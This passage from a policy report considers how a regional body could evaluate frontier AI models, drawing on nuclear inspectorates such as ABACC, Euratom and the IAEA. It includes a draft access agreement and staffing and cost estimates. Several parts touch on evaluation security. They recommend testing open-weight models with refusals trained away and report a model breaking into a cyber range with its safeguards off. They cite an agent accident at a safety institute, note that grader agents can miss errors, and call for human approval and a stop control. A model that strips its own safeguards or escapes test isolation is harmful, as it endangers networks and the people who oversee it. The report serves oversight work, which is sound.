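### What a region can bargain with

A large market gives a developer a reason to cooperate, especially if customers can go elsewhere, as they increasingly can. RUSI notes that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

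A region can use access to its market as leverage by requiring a test before a model goes on sale there. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1.3 billion a year in the region. Waiting four weeks for the test costs it at most a thirteenth of that, $100 million, while refusing the test costs it the full amount. The delay also hurts the region, whose hospitals and businesses get the model a month late. This pressure works better on a company than on its government. If the US government holds a model back for security reasons, an American company's lost sales in Jakarta are unlikely to change that decision.

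Procurement has the same weakness. Joint purchasing clauses can give developers a commercial reason to grant access, but the American government also buys from them, and RUSI argues that good relations with it help developers win its contracts. A developer that has to choose will probably side with the American government, the larger customer. Procurement is therefore most useful for getting access to the finished systems that governments buy, which Washington has little reason to protect.

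Data centres in the region are a convenient place to test models, because evaluators could work on site and the parameters would never have to leave. Governments should negotiate this access before they grant a permit, since threatening to close a finished data centre would deter future investors. But a model hosted in the region is still subject to American control. The June order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, so it would have shut out a Malaysian evaluator in Johor as well as a British one in London.

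Language skills are probably the most useful thing a region can offer developers, since those in California are likely to lack them as much as laboratories in London do. Regional projects such as SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa suggest that some of this expertise already exists. In return for access, a regional body can give the developer a list of faults to fix. The US government has little reason to object to a test of a model's medical advice in Lao. CEPA points out that national institutes can also provide security information that companies lack. A regional body could do the same only if its members trusted it with intelligence.

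A record of keeping secrets takes the longest to build. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so developers have had many chances to see how it handles confidential material. The British government also says little about this work. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saying little reassures developers but makes it hard for the public to notice when access stops. A new body could build its record by starting with less sensitive models and asking outside security experts to inspect its precautions.

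### One state or a bloc

A bloc can offer a developer more customers and languages than any of its members can, but it is also more likely to leak confidential material. If each of eleven governments had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹). The body should therefore let only its own evaluators use the model, and remove the developer's secrets from the results it sends to governments.

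A bloc is also slow to react. Britain needed one minister to lobby Washington, but eleven governments could easily take 17 days to agree on a letter. Members should decide in advance who will speak for them in such a dispute, and let the body's director negotiate access without a vote.

A single state can use its diplomatic ties to gain access more easily than a regional body can. The United States might grant Singapore access that it would refuse to a body whose members include close partners of China. Singapore could then run the tests that require this access and share its conclusions with the other members, if the terms of access allowed. But it would have a reason to protect its privileged position, and the other members would again depend on tests that someone else chose.

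A bloc with strong legal powers may get less voluntary help. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. A body that measures models but cannot ban them should seem less threatening, though developers will know that its members can act on the results.

### Testing open-weight models

A regional body can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can download the parameters, remove the safeguards, examine the internals and retrain the model, which developers of closed models rarely allow. It still lacks the training records unless the developer publishes them. It also cannot test the model before release, and if it finds a problem, it cannot recall the copies that other people have already downloaded.

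Evaluating open-weight models is useful because local companies and public services can build on them. Evaluators should test both the published version and one they have retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests, since any skilled user could do the same. These tests need the same isolation as tests of a closed model without safeguards, or evaluators may repeat AISI's accident.

Larger institutes do this work too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers some open-source models to track how abilities spread. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island".

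The strongest models, however, are closed. RUSI reports that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed sharply and that some open models come close to the leaders on cyber tests, but closed models remain better at the hardest kinds of hacking. A body that tests only open-weight models will miss the most capable systems, including those that companies keep for internal use, as well as the filters and tools that developers add to their commercial products. A government that read only its reports could wrongly conclude that no model yet has a capability that a closed model already has.

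Reports from institutes with better access can partly make up for what a regional body cannot test itself, and they also help it anticipate what open models will soon be able to do. If open models trail closed ones by six months and a British report describes a new hacking ability in January, the region has until about July to protect its networks before anyone can download a model with that ability. In May 2026 AISI agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings and work on evaluation methods. A regional body could seek a similar agreement, although AISI's promises to developers may limit what it can pass on.

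### A model access agreement

To test closed models, the body needs an agreement with each developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Evaluators should get only the access they need, only for as long as they need it, and both sides should plan as if somebody will break in. Google supported the project, so a developer had a stake in it, but these precautions are standard in computer security.

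The following draft applies those principles. Its periods, like those in the founding agreement, are negotiable.

1. **Scope.** The Developer gives the Body access to each major new model, with and without its safeguards. The public interface is enough for a minor update. If a model's abilities have increased sharply, the Body may also examine its internals, while the parameters stay on the Developer's servers.
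2. **Timing.** Access starts at least 20 business days before the model goes on sale in member states. Days when the access does not work do not count.
3. **Information.** The Developer describes the instructions, tools and filters in the finished product and summarises its own test results. It names one person to answer the Body's questions.
4. **Security.** Only named evaluators may use the access, through personal accounts that expire when the test ends. Their computers can connect to the Developer's servers and nothing else. The Body logs all use, and each side tells the other about a suspected breach within 24 hours.
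5. **Publication.** The founding agreement's deadlines for comment and publication apply. The Developer may ask the Body to remove trade secrets, but it may not change the findings. The Body states what access it had and for how long.
6. **Changes to the model.** The Developer gives 10 business days' notice before it retrains the model, connects it to new tools or weakens its safeguards. It reports urgent repairs on the same day. The Body may test again, and it can use the old version for 12 months to check its earlier results.
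7. **Government interference.** If a government asks or orders the Developer to delay or refuse access, the Developer tells the Body within two working days, unless the law forbids it. Once the obstacle is gone, the Body gets its full 20 days.
8. **Disputes.** An expert whom both sides have chosen in advance decides within five working days. As with appeals under the founding agreement, testing continues meanwhile, unless the dispute concerns a security breach.
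9. **Duration.** The agreement lasts three years. If the Developer breaks it, the Body may say so publicly, and member states may stop buying the model.

Clause 2 ties the deadline to sales in the region, so the developer can still launch at home on time. If American officials insist on testing first, their 30 days plus the regional body's 20 business days would make the wait about 58 days, compared with about 30 if the tests run side by side. The body should ask for parallel testing, but it cannot count on getting it.

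Clause 6 lists the kinds of change that must be reported, because a duty to report every altered file would cover trivial edits but miss new tools or weaker filters outside the file.

Although Clause 7 cannot override a government's order, it stops a developer from passing off a political refusal as a technical delay and gives member states an early chance to protest. The British public learned of the White House's request from the press.

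The three-year term protects the body's independence, because a developer that dislikes one report must still submit its next model or publicly break its commitment.

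## Recruiting, training and paying for technical staff

Under the draft access agreement, a developer lets the body's evaluators use a new model for at least 20 business days before it goes on sale. If a thorough test takes 60 person-days, three trained people have to be free for all 20 days, whenever the developer is ready. A regional body can keep these people on its payroll, as Euratom does, or borrow them from their usual employers for a few weeks a year, as ABACC does.

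### ABACC's borrowed inspectors

In 2024 ABACC had a regular staff of 23, made up of 12 secretariat members (six each from Brazil and Argentina) and 11 administrative and support workers. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it also had a list of 100 inspectors, 53 from Brazil and 47 from Argentina. Each government nominates its own inspectors, ABACC's commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. It called up 55 that year.

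Those 55 people carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant designs. The work took 543 inspector-days, but the inspectors were available to ABACC for about 1,200 days. The difference presumably covers travel, preparation and waiting. On average, an employer gave up a specialist for about 22 days, of which about 10 were spent on inspection. Dunlap's figure of 889 inspector-days for 2020 could count either days worked or days available, so it cannot be used to tell whether the workload has grown or shrunk since.

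The number of inspections is a poor measure of the work involved. In 2024 inspectors made 91 visits in Argentina and 82 in Brazil, but spent 156 inspector-days in Argentina and 387 in Brazil. Much of the difference came from the Angra 2 power station in Brazil, which moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September while ABACC kept inspectors there almost continuously. ABACC gives two figures for the resulting rise in its total inspection effort, nearly 40% and 60%, which would mean roughly 150 to 200 extra inspector-days. An agency with a long list of part-time inspectors can handle a temporary increase like that by calling up more of them.

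Three full-time inspectors working 180 days a year could in theory have covered almost all of the 543 days, and seven could cover 1,200. A small permanent team could therefore handle the workload, but borrowing 55 people gives ABACC specialists in several kinds of plant and lets it work at several sites at once. It has also let dozens of people in each country see the other country's plants for themselves.

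If the budget was still about $5 million, the figure Dunlap reported in 2022, each inspection or design visit in 2024 cost about $29,000. The full cost may be higher, because employers go without their specialists. If each of the 1,200 days costs an employer $600 that ABACC does not repay, the two countries are spending about $0.7 million more than the budget shows.

People who inspect for only ten days a year also need frequent training. In 2024 ABACC held four courses and two workshops, each lasting four or five days, filling 51 places in total. Inspectors spent a combined total of about 209 days in class, nearly two days for every five they spent inspecting. Training continues as equipment changes and new inspectors join. In August 2025 ABACC taught 12 Brazilian inspectors about the surveillance systems in Argentine plants, including two new technologies. Ten new Argentine inspectors took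 the general course in October 2026, according to ABACC. The agency had 98 inspectors on its list in 2025 and carried out 119 inspections that year.

### Euratom's career inspectors

By 2017 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, all of them permanent EU officials with security clearance and accreditation in every member state. In 2016 they made 1,167 inspections, about nine per inspector, and almost a tenth were unannounced. Nearly 60% of the inspectors had done the job for more than 15 years.

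Some newcomers will have much shorter careers there. In early 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for five inspectors to join a unit of about 40 staff, which covers enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants in six countries. The other inspection unit also has 40 staff and covers reactors, fuel stores and several hundred other places (European Commission, *Vacancy notice AST Euratom inspector*, 2026). Together the units have about 80 staff, compared with the earlier figure of 130 inspectors, but that figure may include people in other units, and Euratom no longer has to inspect Britain's large nuclear sites.

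An outside candidate gets a temporary contract of one to four years, which the Commission can extend once, by up to two years. An inspector hired this way therefore leaves within six years, long before gaining as much experience as most inspectors had in 2017. The Commission gives priority to existing officials and to people who have passed the EU's recruitment competitions, so temporary inspectors may remain a minority. If they became the majority, Euratom would lose inspectors just as they had got to know the plants well.

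The Commission does not expect recruits to be nuclear specialists. For the five posts, it considered a scientific or technical background an advantage but did not require one, and applicants without a degree could qualify with a school diploma and three years of relevant work. Recruits go through security vetting, a training programme and nine months of probation, and they make their first inspections alongside experienced colleagues. Euratom can train beginners this way because it has enough experienced inspectors to accompany them. A new AI body will have none at first, so it will have to hire or borrow its first few experts before it can take on trainees.

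| | ABACC | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 23 regular staff (2024) | More than 130 inspectors (2017); two inspection units of about 40 staff each (2026) |
| Where inspectors come from | 100 part-timers from the nuclear sector, 55 of them called up (2024) | Permanent officials, with some newcomers on temporary contracts |
| Workload | 112 inspections and 61 design visits (2024) | 1,167 inspections (2016) |
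| Sites | 75 (2024) | About 700 (2017) |
| Laboratories | Existing ones in the two countries | The EU's own research centre |

Career inspectors cost far more in total. If each of Euratom's 130 inspectors cost $150,000 a year in pay, pension and office space, they would have cost $19.5 million, about four times ABACC's whole budget. Per inspection, though, that is only about $17,000. The comparison is rough, because the two agencies inspect different mixes of plants and the Euratom figure leaves out equipment, travel and laboratories, but it suggests that permanent staff are good value when there is enough work to keep them busy.

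### Borrowing laboratories

In 2024 ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 measurements on site with portable equipment but took only 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis. That is less than one a week, so if ABACC had its own laboratory, it would have been idle most of the time. Using existing laboratories, sometimes across the border, avoids that waste.

The arrangement has also helped the laboratories to improve. Peixoto told Dunlap that strengthening them was a key part of the agency's mission. One way to do this is through regular comparison exercises, in which an organiser sends several laboratories portions of the same material and each measures its portion without knowing the others' results. A laboratory whose result is far from the rest has to look for the cause. ABACC's laboratories take part in exercises that the IAEA organises, and they have planned similar tests with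 the US Department of Energy.

ABACC has also developed its own method for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the gaseous form of uranium that enrichment plants process. The ABACC-Cristallini method collects the gas on small pellets of alumina. The IAEA and laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France tested it. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, certified the method in 2019, but inspectors first used it in a routine inspection in 2024, which suggests that even a technique that works takes a long time to reach the field.

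Euratom relies on the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. *Joint Research Centre's Support to Nuclear Compliance Assurance* describes help that includes an on-site laboratory, tools for inspectors, reference materials and central analysis. The Joint Research Centre's *Nuclear safeguards and non-proliferation* also lists inspector training. In 2017 Euratom depended mainly on two laboratories beside reprocessing plants, at La Hague in France and Sellafield in England. When Britain left, Euratom lost its role at Sellafield along with the plant there.

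A regional AI body could follow ABACC and pay universities to run its tests. A university in Thailand might test a chatbot that Malaysia's health ministry uses, while Malay speakers elsewhere check the answers. Several universities could also run a comparison exercise, using the kind of test of an open-weight model that two rival states might start with. Some of the money would train local students, who could later work as evaluators. But a university that receives research grants from a developer should not test that developer's products, and in a small country it may be hard to find a university without such grants.

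### Inspectors from the inspected industry

ABACC argues that inspectors who work in the nuclear sector are more effective. But their jobs also give them a reason to be lenient, since a company they embarrass might later be an employer, a customer or a partner in a joint project. Crossed inspection removes the worst conflict of interest, because nobody inspects a plant in their own country. It also gives each government a reason to nominate its best people, because Argentina would learn less about Brazil's plants if its inspectors were lenient.

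A milder conflict of interest remains, because both industries benefit from a clean reputation abroad. An inspector who reported a serious breach in the neighbouring country might set off new export controls on both. Career officials are less exposed to this pressure, since they don't have a job at a nuclear company to go back to. A temporary Euratom inspector with a year left on a contract is more exposed, because the companies they inspect are obvious places to look for their next job.

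The conflict is more serious in AI because there are few leading developers, they pay very well, and many of their former employees own shares in them. A rule that excluded anyone who had ever worked for a developer would remove most of this risk, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how these models work. A narrower rule would keep most of them by barring evaluators only from testing the products of a company that had employed them in the past two years, that they own shares in, or that they are discussing a job with. Evaluators who had recently left different developers could then test the products of each other's former employers.

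The body should also put at least one permanent evaluator on every team and have a second person score a sample of the answers without seeing the first scores. This makes it harder for one lenient evaluator to change a result, but it does not help if the whole team designed the test to be easy.

### What Britain had to replace

When Britain decided to leave Euratom, it had to take over work that European inspectors had done for decades. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) divides this work into two layers. The first consists mainly of checking records:

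- Inspectors review each plant's declared technical characteristics from time to time.
- A database checks whether the operators' electronic declarations arrive on time and are complete and consistent.
- Software matches each declared shipment with a declared receipt at another site.
- Inspectors evaluate the operator's measuring equipment and compare the declarations with the plant's own records.

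The second layer is physically checking the material. Britain therefore needed both enough inspectors and an accounting database that worked from the first day, because inspectors can't check a stock against declarations that nobody has collected. Shipments abroad also became harder to check. Euratom had seen both ends of a transfer from England to France, whereas a British database would record only the British end unless the other side shared its data.

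Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave Euratom, and expected to leave two years later. Delays to Brexit and a transition period kept Euratom's rules in force until the end of 2020, so Britain had 45 months to prepare instead of 24. Political decisions set both periods, so neither measures how long it takes to train an inspector. Britain also had a head start that a new AI body would lack, because it already had a nuclear regulator (the Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR), experienced plant operators and a complete set of European rules to imitate. A group of states with no evaluators and no agreed tests should probably plan for at least two years between the founding agreement and the first independent evaluation.

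The British system now works, at least for routine tasks. ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* records that the IAEA carried out 31 inspections at four British facilities. The regulator also assessed how six smaller sites control their material and found the controls adequate at all of them.

Britain could rely on Euratom while it prepared. States setting up an AI body can get similar support by contracting private evaluators or a foreign institute for the first two years. The contract should require the contractor to work alongside the body's own recruits and leave them the test software and logs. Otherwise, when the contract ends, the body will have reports but no staff who can repeat the tests.

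### Competing for AI evaluators

Evaluators are scarce everywhere. If each of the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit could spend 180 days a year on testing, the unit would have 6,480 person-days a year, enough for 108 evaluations of 60 person-days each but only 12 of 540.

Developers recruit from the same small group and can usually pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain's institute has attracted strong technical staff despite lower pay. They call these staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with extra duties such as funding research or leading the government's own use of AI. The chance to work on unreleased models is probably part of the attraction. If so, September's dispute over access threatened recruitment as well as testing, and a regional body without such access will find it harder to compete with developers for staff.

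London also has a good supply of recruits. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain's AI assurance sector, which includes companies that check AI systems for clients, has created 12,500 jobs. Those companies compete with the institute for staff, but they also train people it can hire later. A body in Kuala Lumpur or Nairobi would start with fewer such companies nearby, so more of its recruits would have to move there or work remotely.

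National institutes could lend staff to a regional body. In Southeast Asia the obvious lender is Singapore, but each person it lends leaves one fewer for its own tests. A small institute might agree to 20 days a year if its evaluator came back with new test questions or experience of a model it had not seen. It would be much less willing to give up an evaluator for two years. Long secondments may work better when they bring people into a national institute for training. Laos, for example, could send somebody to Singapore's institute for a year, on condition that they then work for the regional body.

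Deployment testing needs fewer of the scarcest specialists. To judge whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Khmer, the body needs a nurse or doctor who speaks Khmer and has learned to score answers consistently. Euratom trains non-specialists and first sends them out with experienced colleagues, which would suit this work well. It would suit tests for hacking ability much less, because a beginner may not notice when a wrongly configured network is the only reason a model failed.

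The body can also hire fewer engineers if it uses free software instead of writing and maintaining its own. Britain's institute publishes Inspect, a set of tools for building and running evaluations, which several national institutes and independent evaluators use. A secondee who has used Inspect at their home institution can start work sooner.

### The price of a test run

A difficult test can be cheap to run. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that evaluators use to test whether a model can break in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised this one in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the model because its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start. A run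 against active defenders might take longer and cost more.

One run says little about how reliably a model succeeds, so evaluators need to repeat it. The number of runs needed to estimate a success rate to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true rate. The number is largest when p is 50%. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes about 96 runs, or $16,000 at $168 each. A margin of 5 points takes about 384 runs and costs $65,000. Actual bills could be higher, because a few very long runs raise the total without changing the median.

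The price of a run also leaves out most of the human work, so a region that can afford the runs may still be unable to afford the evaluation. Engineers have to design the network, check that it works, watch for accidents and find out why a run failed. An evaluator who costs $200,000 a year and works 180 days on evaluations costs about $1,100 a day, so 60 days of this work cost about $67,000, the price of 400 runs.

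### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents can write test software, start the runs, read the logs and score answers. A person who needs two minutes per answer would take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour days, to judge 10,000 chatbot answers. An agent can do it overnight, and people can then spend a day or two checking its work.

The sample has to be larger than it may seem, because dangerous answers are rare. Suppose the agent marks 200 answers as dangerous and 9,800 as safe. Reviewers read all 200 and agree with the agent, then read 300 randomly chosen "safe" answers and find no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the agent has missed dangerous answers in less than about 1% of the "safe" group. But 1% of 9,800 is 98 answers, so the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers could be anywhere from 2% to almost 3%. The 500 checks take about 17 hours and save the reviewers 40 days, but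 the result is less certain.

Agents are probably least reliable in languages with little training data, which is where a regional body needs them most. A model that writes more harmful answers in such a language may also be worse at recognising them. If the agent and the chatbot use related models, both may make the same mistake about a medicine, and the agent will mark the chatbot's answer as correct. People should therefore check a larger sample of answers in Khmer or Lao than in English, and the agent should run on a model from a different developer than the chatbot's.

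An open-weight model is a good choice for scoring because the body can run it on its own computers, keep the same version for years and avoid sending its secret questions to a company whose products it tests. Agents that run tests need tight limits on what they can access, or they could cause an accident like AISI's. A person should approve the test plan, be able to stop a run, and sign the final report.

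### A worked staffing plan

The following plan is for a small body that carries out 12 evaluations a year, each taking 60 person-days. It needs 12 × 60 = 720 person-days. Four permanent evaluators can supply them at 180 days each, or 36 secondees at 20 days each. Every price below is an assumption:

- A permanent evaluator costs $200,000 a year, including tax and pension.
- The body repays a secondee's employer $800 a day and spends $3,000 a year on each secondee's travel.
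- A director and four other managers and support staff cost $150,000 each. A large pool of secondees needs one more person to organise it.
- Secure rooms and equipment cost $400,000 a year, plus $5,000 per evaluator for vetting and a secure laptop.
- Computing costs $50,000 per evaluation, enough for about 300 runs at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.
- Training costs $10,000 a year for each permanent evaluator and $5,000 for each secondee.

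| Yearly cost | Four permanent evaluators | 36 secondees |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | $800,000 | $684,000 |
| Management and support | $750,000 | $900,000 |
| Security | $420,000 | $580,000 |
| Computing | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Training | $40,000 | $180,000 |
| Total | $2,610,000 | $2,944,000 |

Secondees cost less per day, but the body has to vet, equip and train nine times as many people. If employers lent them free of charge, their total cost would fall to about $2.4 million and borrowing would be the cheaper option. The estimate for secondees is also optimistic. If each secondee spends four of their 20 days on training, the body needs 45 of them. If it got as little work out of each available day as ABACC does, it would need about 80. AI evaluators can do more of their work remotely than nuclear inspectors can, so the body would probably need between 45 and 80.

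In the version with permanent staff, doubling the length of an evaluation to 120 person-days raises the total most, by 33% to about $3.5 million, because the body then needs eight evaluators. Doubling evaluators' pay alone adds 31%, and doubling managers' pay alone adds 29%. Doubling the price of computing adds 23%, while doubling the price of training adds less than 2%.

The length of an evaluation is also the hardest figure to predict. Sixty days may be more than enough to test one welfare chatbot in two languages, but far too few to search a new model for dangerous abilities. Even Britain's institute, with a national government's resources, averaged only about 14 models a year up to the end of 2025. If each evaluation took 540 days, the regional body would need 36 evaluators, as many people as the AI Office has in its evaluation unit. The total cost would then be about $9.5 million, even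 without extra managers or computing. Equal contributions from ASEAN's members might raise $3.3 million, which would pay for the small body but not for one this large.

A team of four is also vulnerable to turnover. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 59%. If the post then stays empty for four months and the replacement needs three months of training, the body loses about 105 person-days, enough for almost two evaluations.

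Three permanent evaluators and nine secondees would supply the same 720 days for about $2.66 million, only $50,000 more than four permanent evaluators. This assumes that the existing managers can organise the secondees. The body could keep another nine secondees vetted and trained in reserve for $90,000 a year. If a permanent evaluator left, six of the reserves, working 20 days each, could cover the gap.

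## Dividing the work with a global verifier

A regional body with four evaluators could finish 12 reports a year, but governments outside the region would have good reason to doubt its findings, because its member states fund it and some may have AI companies to protect. A global verifier could settle these doubts by repeating all 12 evaluations, but then the regional body would serve little purpose. Euratom and the IAEA took about twenty years to find a workable arrangement between these extremes.

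### How Europe answered the charge of self-inspection

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT has to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands already had Euratom inspectors in their plants when they signed the treaty in 1969. They announced that they would ratify it only after reaching an agreement with the IAEA that left Euratom's rights intact. Other countries could fairly object that if the IAEA simply accepted Euratom's findings, the five would be inspecting themselves.

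The negotiations took seven rounds, from November 1971 to July 1972. The five states signed the agreement on 5 April 1973, together with Denmark, Ireland, Euratom and the IAEA. Fischer reports in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that the IAEA's head said the agreement would cover more than half the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons. Exempting Europe would therefore have left a very large gap in the treaty's coverage.

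Article 3 addresses the charge of self-inspection by requiring the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings, partly through measurements and observations of its own. The IAEA must also take account of how effective Euratom's system is, and Article 4 obliges all sides to avoid unnecessary duplication. The IAEA therefore still had to check in Europe, but could do less than it would have done without Euratom. Hungary joined the agreement later, and the Országgyűlés' *2006. évi LXXXII. törvény* (2006), a Hungarian law, reproduces the English text.

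Fischer, who worked for the IAEA, described a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Euratom takes samples from a plant to check the operator's books. The IAEA takes duplicates of some of these samples and compares its results with both the operator's figures and Euratom's. If Euratom had altered its results to protect a plant, some of them would differ from the IAEA's. This works only if inspectors choose the samples at random and the IAEA can check the measurements itself.

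The agreement's protocol, which Spain's energy ministry publishes as *Acuerdo Salvaguarda*, sets out how Euratom and the IAEA divide the work. Euratom collects and checks the operators' reports and sends the IAEA a monthly account of changes. It also tells the IAEA in advance how many items its inspectors will check, of what type and with what contents, so that the IAEA can decide whether to attend. For each plant, the two sides agree on a maximum number of inspector-days under normal conditions. This arrangement gives Europe lighter IAEA inspection, but the limit holds only while Euratom keeps supplying information and doing its share of the inspections.

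The IAEA also kept control of its final judgement. If its Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states, finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, the Board can take the matter to the UN Security Council. Five arbitrators can settle most other disputes under the agreement, but they cannot overturn that finding.

### From observation to partnership

Under the 1973 protocol, IAEA inspectors normally observed Euratom inspectors at work. They took their own measurements only when the two sides had planned it or when an unforeseen problem made it essential. At some types of plant, inspectors from both organisations worked in joint teams.

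Both methods sent two inspectorates to do one job. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, in *Safeguards in the European Union*, report that a uranium fuel plant inspected under the observation method required 450 IAEA inspector-days a year. Two plants making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, required 650 and 400 under joint teams. These three plants took up about half of the roughly 3,000 inspector-days the IAEA used each year under the agreement. In 1990 the IAEA also took more than 300 samples for analysis. Euratom presumably took at least as many, which would mean the two organisations' laboratories analysed over 600 samples when about half would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

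In September 1991 a joint committee of the IAEA and Euratom set up a working group, which recommended ending both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach.

Its main rule was "one job, one person". Suppose a stocktake involves weighing drums and checking seals. In a joint team, an inspector from each organisation might attend both tasks. Under the rule, a Euratom inspector could weigh the drums while an IAEA inspector checked the seals, and both organisations would use both sets of results. Quality checks would give each organisation enough confidence to draw its own conclusion.

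Shared equipment could replace some visits. At one mixed-oxide plant, the organisations planned to install instruments that would let inspectors come for four or five days a month instead of staying continuously. At 40 power reactors that used ordinary uranium fuel, they planned one full stocktake a year and three shorter inspections, each of which a single inspector from either organisation could carry out. A Euratom inspector could install or remove a sealed camera unit without anyone from the IAEA present. A device on the unit showed where it had been, and staff from both organisations reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

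The organisations also agreed to share laboratory analysis, so that inspectors would take and transport fewer samples, and to cooperate on research and training. Plant operators benefited too, because they had fewer visits and only one set of procedures to follow.

### How much the partnership saved

The IAEA's effort under the agreement fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200 by the time Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote in 1995. Two large plants also shut during that period, so the partnership produced only part of this 60% cut.

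Its effect is clearer at individual plants. Inspection at one German uranium fuel plant fell from 450 inspector-days a year to 65. At two mixed-oxide plants, it fell from about 650 to 330 and from about 410 to 290. The three plants account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved. The mixed-oxide plant with the larger fall was not fully operating at the time, so the uranium plant is the clearest evidence.

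Inspections at the German plant had gone well beyond the IAEA's own requirements, and much of the saving came from cutting them back to those requirements and sending one inspector to each interim visit. The IAEA could perhaps have made some of these cuts without a partnership. Thorstensen and Chitumbo also managed safeguards for the IAEA, so they had an interest in presenting the reform as a success. Still, an 86% reduction at one plant shows how much effort two inspectorates can waste when neither relies on the other's work. The IAEA used some of the time it saved to inspect in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

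### Where partnership becomes delegation

The new approach could have revived the charge of self-inspection, because a Euratom inspector would sometimes work alone. In June 1992 Blix told the IAEA's Board that he expected member states to accept a genuine partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and be able to reach independent conclusions.

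The IAEA can use a partner's work without delegating the job to it, provided the IAEA could find out if the partner were lying. Suppose a Euratom inspector reports that all 40 seals in a store are intact. If the IAEA just files the report, it has delegated the job. If it can review footage from a camera that nobody can tamper with unnoticed, and sometimes sends its own inspector to recheck the seals, it would probably discover a false report, so it doesn't have to take Euratom's word for it.

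In 1995, engineers were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the surveillance systems, so the IAEA probably had to trust Euratom more with that system than Blix's principle allowed.

### ABACC's protocol with the IAEA

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement on 13 December 1991, about four months before the New Partnership Approach (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). The agreement's protocol copies much of Euratom's but adds an opening principle that ABACC and the IAEA must each reach independent conclusions. It also requires them to work jointly wherever feasible and requires the IAEA to protect technological secrets, the issue that later caused the quarrel at Resende.

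| | Euratom protocol (1973) | ABACC protocol (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines plant designs | Euratom and the IAEA jointly | ABACC and the IAEA each do so |
| How the IAEA takes part in inspections | By observing Euratom's inspectors where that is enough | By working jointly with ABACC where feasible |
| What the IAEA receives | Working papers if it attended, inspection reports if it did not | Reports on all ABACC inspections under the agreement |
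| Who sits on the liaison committee | Euratom and the IAEA | ABACC, the IAEA and the two states |

Under both protocols, ABACC and the IAEA normally take their samples together from the same randomly selected material. A large difference between their results then means that one measurement is wrong or somebody has interfered, whereas results from separate containers might differ only because the containers held different material. Random selection also stops either inspectorate from choosing containers that it knows to be full.

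ABACC sends the IAEA its inspection reports, and the IAEA takes ABACC's work into account when it decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect. As in Europe, the agreed number of inspector-days applies only if the regional body meets certain conditions. A liaison committee meets at least once a year to review the arrangement. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has not met the conditions, the committee must meet as soon as possible, and it can propose a different level of inspection. The IAEA can take urgent action without waiting for the committee.

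The protocol also requires the IAEA to treat ABACC no less favourably than any regional system of comparable independence and technical effectiveness, which in practice means Euratom. Euratom's new partnership with the IAEA in 1992 therefore gave ABACC grounds to ask for similar terms, once it could show that its inspections were as good as Euratom's.

### Proposals for a global AI verifier

A regional AI body has no equivalent of the IAEA to sign such a protocol with. Researchers have proposed several, which differ widely on how soon inspections should begin.

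*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an International AI Agency could grow out of the network of national institutes and the international AI summits. Trial inspections of data centres would come only in a fifth phase and cover only the largest sites. Inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The IAEA also started slowly, agreeing its model inspection rules for the NPT some thirteen years after its founding.

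*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would create a technical body for verification and a procedure for challenge inspections modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even under this ambitious plan, the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China, would not have to rely on a global body alone. They would also run their own verification, building on their intelligence services.

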